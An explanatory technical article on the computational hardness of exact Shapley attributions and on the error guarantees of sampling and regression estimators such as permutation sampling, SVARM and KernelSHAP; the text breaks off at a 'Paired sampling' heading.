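# Approximation guarantees for Shapley explanations when exact computation is intractable

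## Shapley attributions and four kinds of error guarantee

A Shapley attribution divides the output of a predictive model among the features of a single input. If a model turns down a loan application, the applicant may want to know how much income, age or a past default affected the decision, and the attribution gives one number for each. Lloyd Shapley proposed the idea in cooperative game theory in 1953, as a way for players to share what they earn together. In 2017 Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee named the machine-learning version SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations.

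A Shapley value is an average over every way of combining the features, and for many common models nobody knows a fast algorithm that computes it exactly. Practitioners use estimates instead, so it matters what kind of accuracy an estimation method can guarantee. It might guarantee an error below 0.05, an error below 5% of the value, the correct sign, or the correct order of the features. Some of these guarantees are far harder to achieve than others.

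### Coalitions and value functions

Take a model f with n features and an input x. A coalition S is a subset of the features, treated as the ones whose values are known. A value function v assigns each coalition a number v(S), the model's output when only the features in S are known. Most models cannot run with inputs missing, so v needs a rule for filling the gaps. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, define the three common ones:

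$$v_{\text{base}}(S)=f(x_S;\,z^{\text{ref}}_{\bar S})\qquad v_{\text{int}}(S)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\,[f(x_S;\,z_{\bar S})]\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\,[f(z)\mid z_S=x_S]$$

The baseline value function fills in the features outside S from one fixed reference input. The interventional value function draws them from a distribution D, ignoring the known features, and averages the outputs. The conditional value function averages over only the inputs that agree with x on the known features, so a known postcode changes the incomes it fills in. In practice, D is often a finite sample of inputs, called the background data. *QuadraSHAP* (2026), a method for a restricted family of models, takes the interventional average over such a sample and notes that a sample of one gives the baseline version. KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP, two widely used algorithms, typically compute interventional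 values, according to Marzouk and colleagues.

### The Shapley formula

When feature i joins a coalition S, the change v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) is its marginal contribution. Its Shapley value φᵢ is a weighted sum of these changes over all coalitions that lack i, with N standing for the full set of features:

$$\varphi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

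The features can join one at a time in n! possible orders. Those in S can precede i in |S|! arrangements, and the rest can follow in (n − |S| − 1)! arrangements, so the weight |S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n! is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The Shapley value is therefore the average marginal contribution of i over all orders, which is why one can estimate it by drawing orders at random.

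Within any one order the marginal contributions telescope: each step starts from the value at which the last one ended, and the total is v(N) − v(∅). Averaging over orders leaves that total unchanged, which gives the efficiency property:

$$\sum_{i\in N}\varphi_i=v(N)-v(\varnothing)$$

A toy case shows how much the filling rule matters. Two binary features always carry the same value, 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the model returns the first one. For the input (1, 1), the conditional rule gives each feature 1/4, since learning the second feature reveals the first. The interventional rule gives the first feature 1/2 and the second 0. With (0, 0) as the reference input, the baseline rule gives the first feature 1 and the second 0. Efficiency holds each time, but the attributions sum to 1/2 under the first two rules and to 1 under the third. Sarpong and Commey (2026) write in their survey *Local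 Additive Feature Attribution* that the value function is often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley attribution, and that the interventional and conditional versions agree only when the features are independent. An error guarantee therefore applies only to the chosen v. An estimate within 0.01 of the interventional value can still miss the conditional value by 0.25, as it would for both features here.

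### A classifier with four features

*On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2021) works through a classifier small enough to check by hand. The classifier accepts or rejects conference submissions using four yes-or-no features: whether the submission follows the guidelines (fg), has a deep theoretical result (dtr), offers a new framework (nf), and has nice applications (na). It accepts a submission that follows the guidelines and has either a deep theoretical result or both a new framework and nice applications. The submission to explain has every feature except the theoretical result, and the classifier accepts it, so v(N) = 1.

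Arenas and colleagues use the uniform distribution, under which all 16 possible papers are equally likely. The features are then independent, and the interventional and conditional values coincide. The classifier accepts 5 of the 16, so v(∅) = 5/16. For dtr, whose value is "no", the formula has eight terms:

| Features already known | v before dtr joins | v after dtr joins | Marginal contribution | Weight |
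|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5/16 | 1/8 | −3/16 | 1/4 |
| fg | 5/8 | 1/4 | −3/8 | 1/12 |
| nf | 3/8 | 1/4 | −1/8 | 1/12 |
| na | 3/8 | 1/4 | −1/8 | 1/12 |
| fg, nf | 3/4 | 1/2 | −1/4 | 1/12 |
| fg, na | 3/4 | 1/2 | −1/4 | 1/12 |
| nf, na | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/12 |
| fg, nf, na | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |

The weighted sum is −9/64. The missing theorem counts against the paper unless the framework and the applications are both already known, in which case it makes no difference. The same calculation gives 23/64 for fg and 15/64 each for nf and na. The four values add up to 44/64 = 11/16 = 1 − 5/16, as efficiency requires.

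### Why exact computation is intractable

Eight terms per feature are easy to sum, but with n features there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ terms for each, about half a million for 20 features and 6 × 10²⁹ for 100. Some models, however, have a structure that makes even a long sum easy to compute. Arenas and colleagues give an algorithm for logical circuits in which the inputs to an OR gate are never true together and the inputs to an AND gate share no features. The algorithm works up the circuit gate by gate, and its running time grows with the size of the circuit times n². The conference classifier is a circuit of this kind.

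The real obstacle is that Shapley values carry information which is itself hard to compute. Take a classifier M that outputs 0 or 1, with the uniform distribution over its inputs. Then v(∅) is the fraction of all 2ⁿ inputs that M accepts, and rearranging the efficiency property gives

$$\#\{\text{accepted inputs}\}=2^n\Bigl(M(x)-\sum_{i\in N}\varphi_i\Bigr)$$

For the conference classifier this is 16 × (1 − 11/16) = 5. A fast way to compute exact Shapley values would also give a fast way to count accepted inputs, which is called model counting. For many classes of classifier, model counting is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in #P, the class of problems that involve counting solutions that are easy to check. DNF formulas, which accept an input when it meets every condition on at least one of several lists, are one such class of classifier. Researchers widely believe that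 no polynomial-time algorithm solves a #P-hard problem.

Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2021), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, prove that when features are independent, computing Shapley values is as hard as computing the model's expected output, up to polynomial factors. By the efficiency property, Shapley values sum to the model's output minus its expected output, so computing them also gives the expected output. To compute Shapley values from expected outputs, they use the fact that the Shapley formula needs only the sum of v(S) over all coalitions of each size, which is n + 1 sums for n remaining features. They shift the feature probabilities in n + 1 different ways, compute the expected output under each, and solve the resulting linear equations for the sums. Shapley values can therefore be computed in polynomial time for linear regression, decision trees and ensembles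 that add up the outputs of trees. Computing them is #P-hard for logistic regression and neural networks with sigmoid activations, even with independent features.

The filling rule can determine whether a model's exact Shapley values are tractable to compute. When background data supply the distribution, Marzouk and colleagues report polynomial-time algorithms for the baseline and interventional values of a decision tree, while the conditional values are NP-hard. For neural networks and tree ensembles that classify by vote, they prove hardness results even for baseline values.

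### The complexity classes behind the limits

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof, called a certificate. Whether a classifier accepts any input is in NP, because one accepted input proves that it does. coNP is the class for which every "no" has a short certificate. It includes the question of whether a classifier accepts every input, since one rejected input proves that it doesn't.

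Two further classes, RP and BPP, concern randomized algorithms that run in polynomial time. A problem is in RP if some such algorithm accepts every "yes" case with probability at least 3/4 and never accepts a "no" case. A problem is in BPP if some such algorithm has an error probability of at most 1/4 on each case, whether "yes" or "no". Repeating the algorithm and taking a majority vote can make this probability arbitrarily small.

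An FPRAS, or fully polynomial-time randomized approximation scheme, is a randomized algorithm that achieves any requested relative error ε in time polynomial in the input size and 1/ε. Some problems that are intractable to solve exactly have an FPRAS. For example, counting the inputs that a DNF formula accepts is #P-hard, but it has had an FPRAS since 1989. Arenas and colleagues prove that computing Shapley values for DNF formulas has no FPRAS unless NP = RP.

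That condition, NP = RP, would give every problem in NP a fast randomized algorithm. Hardly anyone in the field expects it to hold, but nobody has disproved it. A disproof would also prove that P ≠ NP, because every problem solvable in polynomial time is in RP and every problem in RP is in NP. P versus NP was still open in December 2026, when Lance Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that he did not expect a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine".

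A related assumption, the exponential time hypothesis, held that 3-SAT, the standard NP-complete problem of satisfying a logical formula in n variables, takes time 2ᶜⁿ for some constant c > 0. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) recounts, and Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) then gave another proof. Both algorithms also count solutions, a task close to the Shapley problem. Their running time is below exponential but still well above polynomial, so they don't change #P-hardness or the NP = RP condition. They also don't help in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes any formula that fits in a computer's memory.

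### Four guarantees

We write φ̂ᵢ for a randomized algorithm's estimate of φᵢ, and δ for the failure probability, the chance that the guarantee does not hold on a given run. This probability is over the algorithm's random draws, with the model, the input and v held fixed.

An additive guarantee bounds the error by a fixed distance ε, in the units of the model's output:

$$\Pr\bigl(|\hat\varphi_i-\varphi_i|\le\varepsilon\bigr)\ge 1-\delta$$

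A relative guarantee bounds it by a fraction ε of the true value's own size, with ε between 0 and 1:

$$\Pr\bigl(|\hat\varphi_i-\varphi_i|\le\varepsilon\,|\varphi_i|\bigr)\ge 1-\delta$$

Arenas and colleagues use this definition with a success probability of 3/4. If the true value is zero, the permitted error is also zero, so the estimate must be exact.

A sign guarantee concerns only the direction of a feature's influence. With sgn equal to −1, 0 or 1, it reads

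$$\Pr\bigl(\operatorname{sgn}\hat\varphi_i=\operatorname{sgn}\varphi_i\bigr)\ge 1-\delta$$

Any relative guarantee with ε below 1 implies it, because an error smaller than the value cannot carry the estimate across zero.

A full ranking guarantee requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every pair of features satisfies φ̂ᵢ > φ̂ⱼ exactly when φᵢ > φⱼ. The weaker top-k form requires only a set of k features, none of which has a smaller Shapley value than any feature left out. The difficulty of the top-k form depends on the gap between the k-th and (k + 1)-th largest values. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), which applies Shapley values to reranking and pruning context, states its top-k sampling requirement in terms of that gap.

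A ranking depends on several estimates, so their error guarantees must all hold at once. If each of n guarantees fails with probability at most δ/n, the probability that any of them fails is at most δ.

### What each guarantee yields for the conference classifier

In decimals, the four values are about 0.359 for fg, 0.234 for nf and na, and −0.141 for dtr. If every estimate has an additive error of at most 0.05, all four have the correct sign, because the estimate for dtr is at most −0.091 and the others are at least 0.184. The estimate for fg also remains the highest, since it is at least 0.309 and the others are at most 0.284. But its lead can be as small as 0.025. A reader who knows only the estimates and the tolerance could not prove from that lead that fg has the highest value, because two errors of 0.05 in opposite directions can create a gap of 0.1 between equal values.

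Estimates with this tolerance can't establish whether nf and na are tied. Either estimate may be larger, and even if the two are equal, the true values could differ by up to 0.1. A person who can read the classifier's rule can see that the two features are interchangeable, but the estimates alone don't establish this. Rounding would work in this small case because, under the uniform distribution, every Shapley value of a four-feature yes-or-no classifier is a multiple of 1/192. An additive error below 1/384 is therefore small enough to recover each value exactly. With more features, the values can be much closer together. If a classifier of n yes-or-no features rejects only the input opposite to x in every feature, each feature of x has a Shapley value of 1/(n × 2ⁿ). For 100 features, that is less than 10⁻³², and rounding would need an even smaller additive error to distinguish it from zero.

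A relative error bound of 10% is stricter here. It allows an error of 0.036 on fg and 0.023 on nf and na, but only about 0.014 on dtr, the value smallest in magnitude. Each tolerance depends on the value being estimated, so an algorithm that is not given the values cannot compute the tolerances in advance.

The gap between additive and relative error widens as the number of features grows, because efficiency fixes the sum of the features' Shapley values. If 1,000 features with no negative values shared the same total of 11/16, their average would be about 0.0007 and at most 13 of them could exceed 0.05. An algorithm could report zero for the other 987 and still meet an additive guarantee of 0.05, but its relative error would be 100% on every one whose true value was not zero. *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (2026) derives the same effect for games whose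 players are datasets. Under a non-degeneracy condition, the exact value shrinks like log I / I as the size I of the game grows, so an additive error that tends to zero may still be large relative to the value unless it shrinks faster than log I / I.

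## Additive error from sampling feature orderings

Permutation sampling estimates Shapley values from a random sample of the n! orderings. Mann and Shapley proposed this kind of simulation for voting games, and Castro, Gómez and Tejada applied it to games in general in 2009. In *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation* (2013), Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues added error bounds that hold for a finite number of orderings. The method gives an additive guarantee for any model whose outputs lie in a known range.

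### Permutation sampling

For the interventional value function, the procedure has four steps:

1. Draw an ordering of the n features uniformly at random, and one background point z.
2. Run the model on z.
3. Replace the feature values of z with those of x one at a time, in the drawn order, and run the model after each replacement. The change in output is the marginal contribution of the feature just added.
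4. Repeat with fresh orderings and fresh background points, m times in all, and average each feature's m contributions.

Each ordering yields one contribution for every feature. It costs n model evaluations, plus a single evaluation of x that all the orderings share.

The conference classifier is small enough that its value function can be computed exactly, so this example uses that function instead of background points. Adding the features in the order fg, dtr, nf, na takes the value from 5/16 to 5/8, 1/4, 1/2 and then 1, so the contributions are 5/16 for fg, −3/8 for dtr, 1/4 for nf and 1/2 for na. The ordering na, nf, fg, dtr gives 1/16 for na, 1/8 for nf, 1/2 for fg and 0 for dtr. After these two orderings, the estimate for dtr is −0.188, against a true value of −0.141, and the estimate for fg is 0.406, against 0.359. The contributions in each ordering add up to 11/16, so the four estimates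 have the correct total although each one is wrong.

Step 1 draws a single background point, although the interventional value function averages over the whole distribution D. The estimate is still unbiased. Write P for the set of features that come before i in the ordering π. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi,z}\bigl[f(x_{P\cup\{i\}};z)-f(x_P;z)\bigr]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\bigl[v_{\text{int}}(P\cup\{i\})-v_{\text{int}}(P)\bigr]=\varphi_i$$

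The first equality averages over z with the ordering held fixed, which works because z is independent of the ordering. The second is the definition of the Shapley value.

Averaging over K background points in each ordering would make the contributions less noisy, but it wastes evaluations. Let A be the part of a contribution's variance that comes from the ordering, and B the part that comes from the background point. A budget that pays for M contributions per feature covers M/K orderings, and the variance of the estimate is (A + B/K)/(M/K) = (AK + B)/M. This is smallest at K = 1. (Conditional values are harder to sample, since each coalition needs draws from its own distribution.)

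### How many orderings are enough

Let r be the range of a feature's marginal contributions, the largest possible value minus the smallest. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that an average of m independent draws is off by ε or more:

$$\Pr\bigl(|\hat\varphi_i-\varphi_i|\ge\varepsilon\bigr)\le 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{2m\varepsilon^2}{r^2}\right)$$

To prove the bound, let X₁, …, Xₘ be the contributions and let λ > 0. By Markov's inequality, the probability of overestimating by at least ε is at most the expectation of exp(λΣ(Xⱼ − φᵢ)) divided by exp(λmε). Because the contributions are independent, this expectation is a product of m factors, each at most exp(λ²r²/8) when the contributions have range r. Setting λ = 4ε/r² minimizes the resulting bound, which becomes exp(−2mε²/r²). The same argument applies to underestimates, which gives the factor of 2 in front.

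All n features need a correct estimate at once, so each may fail with probability at most δ/n. Setting the right-hand side to δ/n and solving for m gives

$$m\ \ge\ \frac{r^2}{2\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}$$

The union bound holds even though the n estimates depend on one another because they share the same orderings; only the orderings must be independent of each other.

In a model with 20 features and outputs between 0 and 1, a feature can change the output by anything from −1 to 1, so r = 2. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 20,000 × ln 800, or about 134,000 orderings, which require 2.67 million model evaluations. For a baseline value function, exact computation requires only about 1.05 million evaluations, one for each of the 2²⁰ coalitions. With 100 background points, exact interventional values require about 105 million evaluations, and sampling requires far fewer.

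The bound depends only weakly on δ and n. Either cutting the failure probability from 5% to 0.1% or going from 20 features to 1,000 raises the number of orderings to 212,000, although with 1,000 features each ordering requires 50 times as many evaluations. Halving ε quadruples the number of orderings and evaluations. Because the number of evaluations is polynomial in n and 1/ε, *The Shapley Value in Database Management* (Bertossi, Livshits and colleagues, 2024) calls this kind of method an additive FPRAS, as distinct from a relative one.

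Castro and colleagues had instead used the central limit theorem, which treats the average as normally distributed, although this is true only in the limit of infinitely many orderings. Maleki and colleagues object that any finite number of orderings m adds a further error, which nobody can quantify without knowing how the contributions are distributed. Bachrach, Markakis and colleagues (2009), in *Approximating power indices*, also avoid the normal approximation, because small errors in the confidence level accumulate over many players.

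Hoeffding's inequality often prescribes more samples than necessary. Bachrach and colleagues tested it on random weighted voting games with 10 to 13 players, where they could compute the exact values, and ran the estimator 10,000 times on each game. In one game with a tolerance of 0.025 and a permitted failure rate of 2.5%, the average error for the Shapley value was 0.004, and about one estimate in 100,000 exceeded the tolerance. In further tests, about a quarter of the prescribed samples were enough. They note that the smaller sample size was enough for the games they tried, whereas the full sample size works for every game.

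### Using the variance

Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, in which contributions jump between the two ends of their range. Many features have contributions that cluster near their average. If σ² is an upper bound on the variance of a feature's contributions, the average of m of them has variance at most σ²/m, and Chebyshev's inequality gives a failure probability of at most σ²/(mε²). With the union bound, the requirement is

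$$m\ \ge\ \frac{n\sigma^2}{\delta\varepsilon^2}$$

This bound needs no range, but the number of orderings it requires grows with 1/δ instead of ln(1/δ). Goldreich's *A Sample of Samplers* remedies this by splitting the sampled orderings into groups, averaging each group, and reporting the median of the averages. If every group is large enough to fail with probability at most 0.1, then ℓ groups produce a bad median with probability below 2^ℓ × 0.1^(ℓ/2). In the example with 20 features, 14 groups of 100,000σ² orderings are enough, for a total of 1.4 million σ², while the plain average needs 4 million σ². However, the medians may not add up to the right total.

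Bernstein's inequality uses both the variance and the range:

$$m\ \ge\ \left(\frac{2\sigma^2}{\varepsilon^2}+\frac{2r}{3\varepsilon}\right)\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}$$

For the same example, the three bounds require these numbers of orderings:

| Standard deviation σ | Hoeffding | Chebyshev | Bernstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the maximum) | 133,693 | 4,000,000 | 134,584 |
| 0.5 | 133,693 | 1,000,000 | 34,315 |
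| 0.2 | 133,693 | 160,000 | 6,239 |
| 0.05 | 133,693 | 10,000 | 1,226 |
| 0.01 | 133,693 | 400 | 905 |

When σ is 0.05, Bernstein's inequality cuts the number of orderings needed by a factor of 109. For smaller σ the reduction levels off, because the second term, which accounts for rare large contributions, does not shrink with the variance. *Adalina* (Li, Yu and Low, 2026) proves a version for whole vectors of estimates. This version drops the second term but doubles the first, and it applies when ε is at most 3σ²/C, where C bounds the length of each centred vector.

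A feature's contribution varies little across orderings when the model is close to additive, because the feature then has about the same effect whichever features came before it. Sampling the background point z also adds variance. In a linear model where feature i has weight wᵢ, its contribution is wᵢ(xᵢ − zᵢ) in every ordering, and the variance of that contribution is wᵢ² times the variance of feature i in the background data.

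σ² is rarely known in advance, and substituting the sample variance breaks the guarantee. For example, suppose a model of 50 yes-or-no features outputs 1 only if all of them are "yes". With an all-"yes" input and an all-"no" baseline, a feature contributes 1 if it comes last in the ordering and 0 otherwise, so its Shapley value is 0.02. In a pilot run of 100 orderings, a given feature has a 13% chance of never coming last. Its sample variance is then zero, and an interval based on that variance contains only 0.

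The empirical Bernstein inequality allows for this. With probability at least 1 − δ, all n estimates satisfy

$$|\hat\varphi_i-\varphi_i|\le\sqrt{\frac{2\hat\sigma_i^2L}{m}}+\frac{7rL}{3(m-1)},\qquad L=\ln\frac{4n}{\delta}$$

where σ̂ᵢ² is the sample variance. In the pilot run the second term alone is about 0.39, if all the analyst knows is that outputs lie between 0 and 1. The allowance costs extra orderings. With 20 features and a sample standard deviation of 0.05, an error of 0.01 takes about 4,800 orderings, four times as many as when the variance is known. The formula also assumes that m was fixed beforehand. An analyst who checks repeatedly and stops once the interval is narrow enough has to divide δ among the checks, for example by allowing δ/(k(k + 1)) for the k-th.

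### Stratifying by coalition size

In the 50-feature example, the size of the coalition determines the contribution completely: it is 1 when 49 features are already known and 0 otherwise. One draw at each size therefore gives exactly 0.02. Stratified sampling exploits this kind of regularity. The Shapley formula gives every coalition size the same total weight, so

$$\varphi_i=\frac1n\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\varphi_i^{(k)}$$

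where φᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the average contribution of feature i to coalitions of size k. The sampler estimates each of these averages separately, which removes the variation between sizes and leaves only the variation within them.

If contributions at size k have range rₖ, and the number of draws at each size is proportional to rₖ, Hoeffding's inequality for the combined estimate has the same form as before, with r replaced by the average of the rₖ. If the analyst knows only that outputs lie between 0 and 1, every rₖ is 2, so the guarantee requires as many draws as before, even if the actual error is smaller.

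Maleki and colleagues analyze games in which v(S) always lies between a|S| and b|S|. The range at coalition size k is then at most 2(b − a)(k + 1), so larger coalitions should get more draws. They bound the error at each size, add up these bounds, and find that the sum is smallest when the number of draws is proportional to (k + 1)^(2/3). Their last simplification of the sum contains a mistake that grows like √n (for two players it replaces 4.16 with 3), but an error bound of the size they state still holds. The average range is (b − a)(n + 1), about half the largest, so by the combined bound stratification needs about a quarter as many draws as sampling that relies on the largest range.

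Drawing contributions separately takes about twice as many evaluations, though. Each separate contribution needs two evaluations, whereas an ordering gives a contribution for every feature at about one evaluation each.

### Reusing each evaluation for many features

Kolpaczki, Bengs and colleagues (2024), in *Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions*, stop sampling contributions altogether. They write the Shapley value as a difference of two averages,

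$$\varphi_i=\mathbb{E}[v(S\cup\{i\})]-\mathbb{E}[v(S)]$$

where S is a random coalition without i, drawn with the Shapley weights. A single value v(A) can then count towards the first average of every feature in A. It can also count towards the second average of every feature outside A.

Their algorithm, SVARM, alternates between two kinds of draw. For the first averages it picks size s with probability proportional to 1/s and then a random coalition of that size. For the second it uses 1/(n − s) instead. These are the only distributions that give every feature the correct Shapley weights. A draw updates any given feature with probability 1/Hₙ, where Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which is about 3.6 for 20 features and 5.2 for 100. After T evaluations, beyond the first 2n that start the averages off, the variance of each estimate is at most

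$$\frac{2H_n}{T}\left(\sigma_{i,+}^2+\sigma_{i,-}^2\right)$$

where the two terms are the variances of v(S ∪ {i}) and v(S). For permutation sampling with the same number of evaluations, the variance is about nσ²/T. The dependence on n has gone from linear to logarithmic.

SVARM does not always improve on permutation sampling, because the variances in the two formulas measure different things. If the value function is exactly additive, each feature's contribution is constant and one ordering gives the exact answer, but coalition values still vary, so SVARM still has an error. The constants in the bounds also affect which method needs fewer evaluations. For outputs between 0 and 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the Hoeffding-type bound of Kolpaczki and colleagues for SVARM comes to about 5 million evaluations for 20 features, nearly twice the 2.67 million for permutation sampling. For 100 features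 it comes to 7.8 million, less than half of permutation sampling's 16.6 million.

Stratified SVARM keeps separate averages for each coalition size, so every evaluation updates every feature's estimate, but it must store on the order of n² running averages. It evaluates all coalitions of sizes 1, n − 1 and n and samples the rest. Kolpaczki and colleagues compared its estimates with exact Shapley values on a language model that rated 14-word film reviews, an image classifier with 14 image regions, and a tree model that predicted income. A variant that never draws the same coalition twice came close to KernelSHAP, a regression method, and beat the other methods they tried.

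Other work measures the total error, the square root of the sum of the n squared errors. If the total error is at most ε, so is the error on each feature. Li and Yu (2024), in *One Sample Fits All*, achieve this with on the order of (n/ε²) ln(n/δ) evaluations by drawing coalition sizes s with probability proportional to 1/√(s(n − s)) and updating all features each time. Li and colleagues reduce the logarithm to ln(1/δ) and the memory to order n by bounding the whole vector of errors at once instead of one feature at a time. With 20 features and the same ε and δ as before, their formula gives about 4.6 million evaluations, whereas the Hoeffding bound for permutation sampling requires over 50 million evaluations to control the total error. Their algorithm, Adalina, also subtracts a running average of v from each value, which lowers the variance without changing the Shapley values. They also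 show that the common trick of evaluating each coalition together with its complement helps whenever v keeps the same sign and can do harm when it doesn't.

### Lower bounds on the number of evaluations

In general, algorithms that can only query the value function cannot avoid the 1/ε² scaling or do without randomness.

Bachrach and colleagues prove limits on estimating the Banzhaf index, a relative of the Shapley value that gives all coalitions equal weight. Any deterministic algorithm with an error below c/√n, for some constant c, needs on the order of 2ⁿ/√n queries. In the proof, an adversary answers 0 to every query that could reveal the player's influence. These answers are consistent with both a game in which the player has no influence and one in which the player is decisive for half of the middle-sized coalitions.

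The same idea gives a stronger limit for Shapley values. Suppose a deterministic algorithm makes a million queries about 100 features, and every answer is 0. Two games fit these answers. In the first, v is 0 everywhere, so feature i has the value 0. In the second, v(S) is 1 for every coalition that contains i and that the algorithm did not query, and 0 otherwise. A million queries can cover all the coalitions containing i of the four smallest and four largest sizes, plus a small part of the next, which together carry about 8% of the total Shapley weight. The Shapley value of i in the second game is therefore at least 0.91. The algorithm gives the same output for both games, so its error in at least one of them is more than 0.45. Random sampling avoids this problem because an adversary choosing the game cannot know in advance which coalitions the algorithm will query.

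Randomized algorithms have their own limit. Canetti, Even and Goldreich (1994), in *Lower Bounds for Sampling Algorithms for Estimating the Average*, consider functions with values 0 and 1 on a huge domain, and ask how many queries it takes to estimate their average. If the average is either 1/2 + ε or 1/2 − ε, the answers look like tosses of a slightly biased coin, and telling the two biases apart takes at least

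$$\frac{1}{4\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{1}{8e\sqrt{\pi}\,\delta}$$

queries, even if the algorithm chooses each query in the light of earlier answers. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001 this is about 8,100. Plain averaging with Hoeffding's inequality needs 38,000, so no method can improve on it by more than a factor of five.

Their theorem concerns uniform averages, but a short argument extends it to Shapley values. Let v(S) be 0 for every coalition S without feature i. For each S with between a quarter and three quarters of the other features, a coin toss determines whether v(S ∪ {i}) is 1 or 0. The coin comes up 1 with probability 1/2 + 4ε in one kind of game and 1/2 − 4ε in the other. The remaining values are 0. The Shapley value of i averages over exponentially many tosses, so it is almost exactly 1/4 + 2ε or 1/4 − 2ε, and each query reveals at most one toss. An estimate within ε identifies the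 coin, and identifying the coin again takes on the order of ln(1/δ)/ε² queries. Permutation sampling is therefore optimal for a single feature, up to a constant factor.

Each further decimal place requires 100 times as many samples, which makes exponentially small errors infeasible. Bachrach and colleagues prove that a randomized algorithm needs exponentially many queries to achieve an error such as 2^(−√n) on the Banzhaf index, even if P = NP. For Shapley values, *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024) gives a simple example in which v is 0 on every coalition except perhaps one. If that coalition contains 50 of 100 features and has the value 1, each of its members has a Shapley value of about 2 × 10⁻³¹. An algorithm can distinguish this from zero only by finding the coalition among some 10²⁹ of the same size. These limits apply to algorithms that treat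 the model as a black box. The exact algorithms for decision trees avoid them by using the model's structure.

### When the output range is unknown or unbounded

A probability lies between 0 and 1, but log-odds and many regression outputs are unbounded, and for these no fixed number of orderings can guarantee a given additive error for every model. Suppose an algorithm always draws m orderings, and a feature contributes 100mc on rare background points, which are drawn with probability 1/(100m), and 0 on all others. Its Shapley value is c, which can be arbitrarily large, but with probability of about 99% all m sampled contributions are 0, as they would be for a feature with no effect. The largest sampled contribution cannot replace r, because the sample may not include any of the rare points.

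For some models, the structure limits how much the output can vary. Each tree in an additive ensemble can change the output by at most the difference between its largest and smallest leaf values. The ensemble's output can therefore vary by at most the sum of these differences, and r is at most twice that sum. Clipping a model's outputs to a chosen interval also restores the guarantee, but the Shapley values are then those of the clipped model.

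Lupia, Mendicelli and colleagues (2017), in *Computing the Shapley Value in Allocation Problems*, divided a university's research score among its researchers. Each publication was worth at most 1 and each researcher could be credited with at most two publications, so every marginal contribution lay between 0 and 2. They also computed a lower limit for each researcher's Shapley value, which let them convert the absolute error bound of Maleki and colleagues into a percentage. For Sapienza University of Rome, with thousands of researchers and publications, they obtained values within 5% of the correct ones with 99% probability, in a matter of hours.

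## Additive error from regression estimators such as KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP fits an additive function to a sample of coalition values and uses the fitted coefficients as estimates of the Shapley values, instead of averaging marginal contributions. Lundberg and Lee introduced the method in 2017 and built it into their SHAP library, where it became one of the most popular ways to explain a model. Nobody proved a finite-sample error bound for it until 2025. The existing bounds cover the combined error of all features, and most depend on a quantity that users cannot compute.

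### Shapley values as a least-squares fit

Give each feature i a fixed number xᵢ, and predict v(S) by adding the numbers of the features in S to v(∅). The numbers must add up to v(N) − v(∅), so that the prediction for the full set is correct. Charnes and colleagues proved in 1988 that, under this constraint, the Shapley values minimize the weighted squared error

$$\sum_{\varnothing\subsetneq S\subsetneq N} w(|S|)\Bigl(v(S)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in S}x_i\Bigr)^2,\qquad w(s)=\frac{1}{\binom{n}{s}\,s\,(n-s)}$$

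Setting the derivatives to zero, with a Lagrange multiplier for the constraint, gives

$$x_i=\frac{v(N)-v(\varnothing)}{n}+\sum_{\varnothing\subsetneq S\subsetneq N}w(|S|)\bigl(n\,\mathbf 1[i\in S]-|S|\bigr)\,v(S)$$

If S has size s and contains i, the coefficient of v(S) is w(s)(n − s) = (s − 1)!(n − s)!/n!, which is the Shapley weight of S \ {i}. If S does not contain i, the coefficient is −w(s)s = −s!(n − s − 1)!/n!, the negative of the Shapley weight of S. The solution is therefore the Shapley formula, with each marginal contribution split into its two coalition values.

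The additive function's coefficients can be exact even when the function fits poorly. In the conference classifier, it predicts 5/16 + 23/64 + 15/64, or about 0.91, for a paper known to follow the guidelines and offer a new framework, but the true value is 0.75. The minimum weighted squared error over all 14 coalitions between the empty and the full set, which we call the misfit R, is 127/4096. The misfit doesn't affect the coefficients when the regression covers every coalition, but it is the source of their error when the regression covers only a sample.

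### KernelSHAP

The sum has 2ⁿ − 2 terms. KernelSHAP draws m coalitions with probability proportional to w(|S|), computes v for each, and minimizes the unweighted squared error over the sample under the same constraint. The error needs no weights because coalitions with larger weights are drawn more often. Each value of v contributes to the estimates for all features. In this section, an evaluation means computing one value of v, which takes one model run for a baseline value function and K runs for an average over K background points. If v is exactly additive, the estimates are exact once the sample determines the coefficients.

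The estimate is the solution of a random system of equations, not an average of independent draws, so Hoeffding's inequality does not apply. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, prove that the estimate's errors become normally distributed as m grows, and they give a formula for each feature's standard error. In a test with four features, the formula matched the observed spread over 1,000 repetitions even at 256 draws. The result is useful because it covers each feature separately, unlike most finite-sample theorems for regression estimators. However, it is a limit theorem, and the user must estimate its terms from the sample, so Maleki and colleagues' objection to the central limit theorem for permutation sampling applies to it too.

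### Paired sampling

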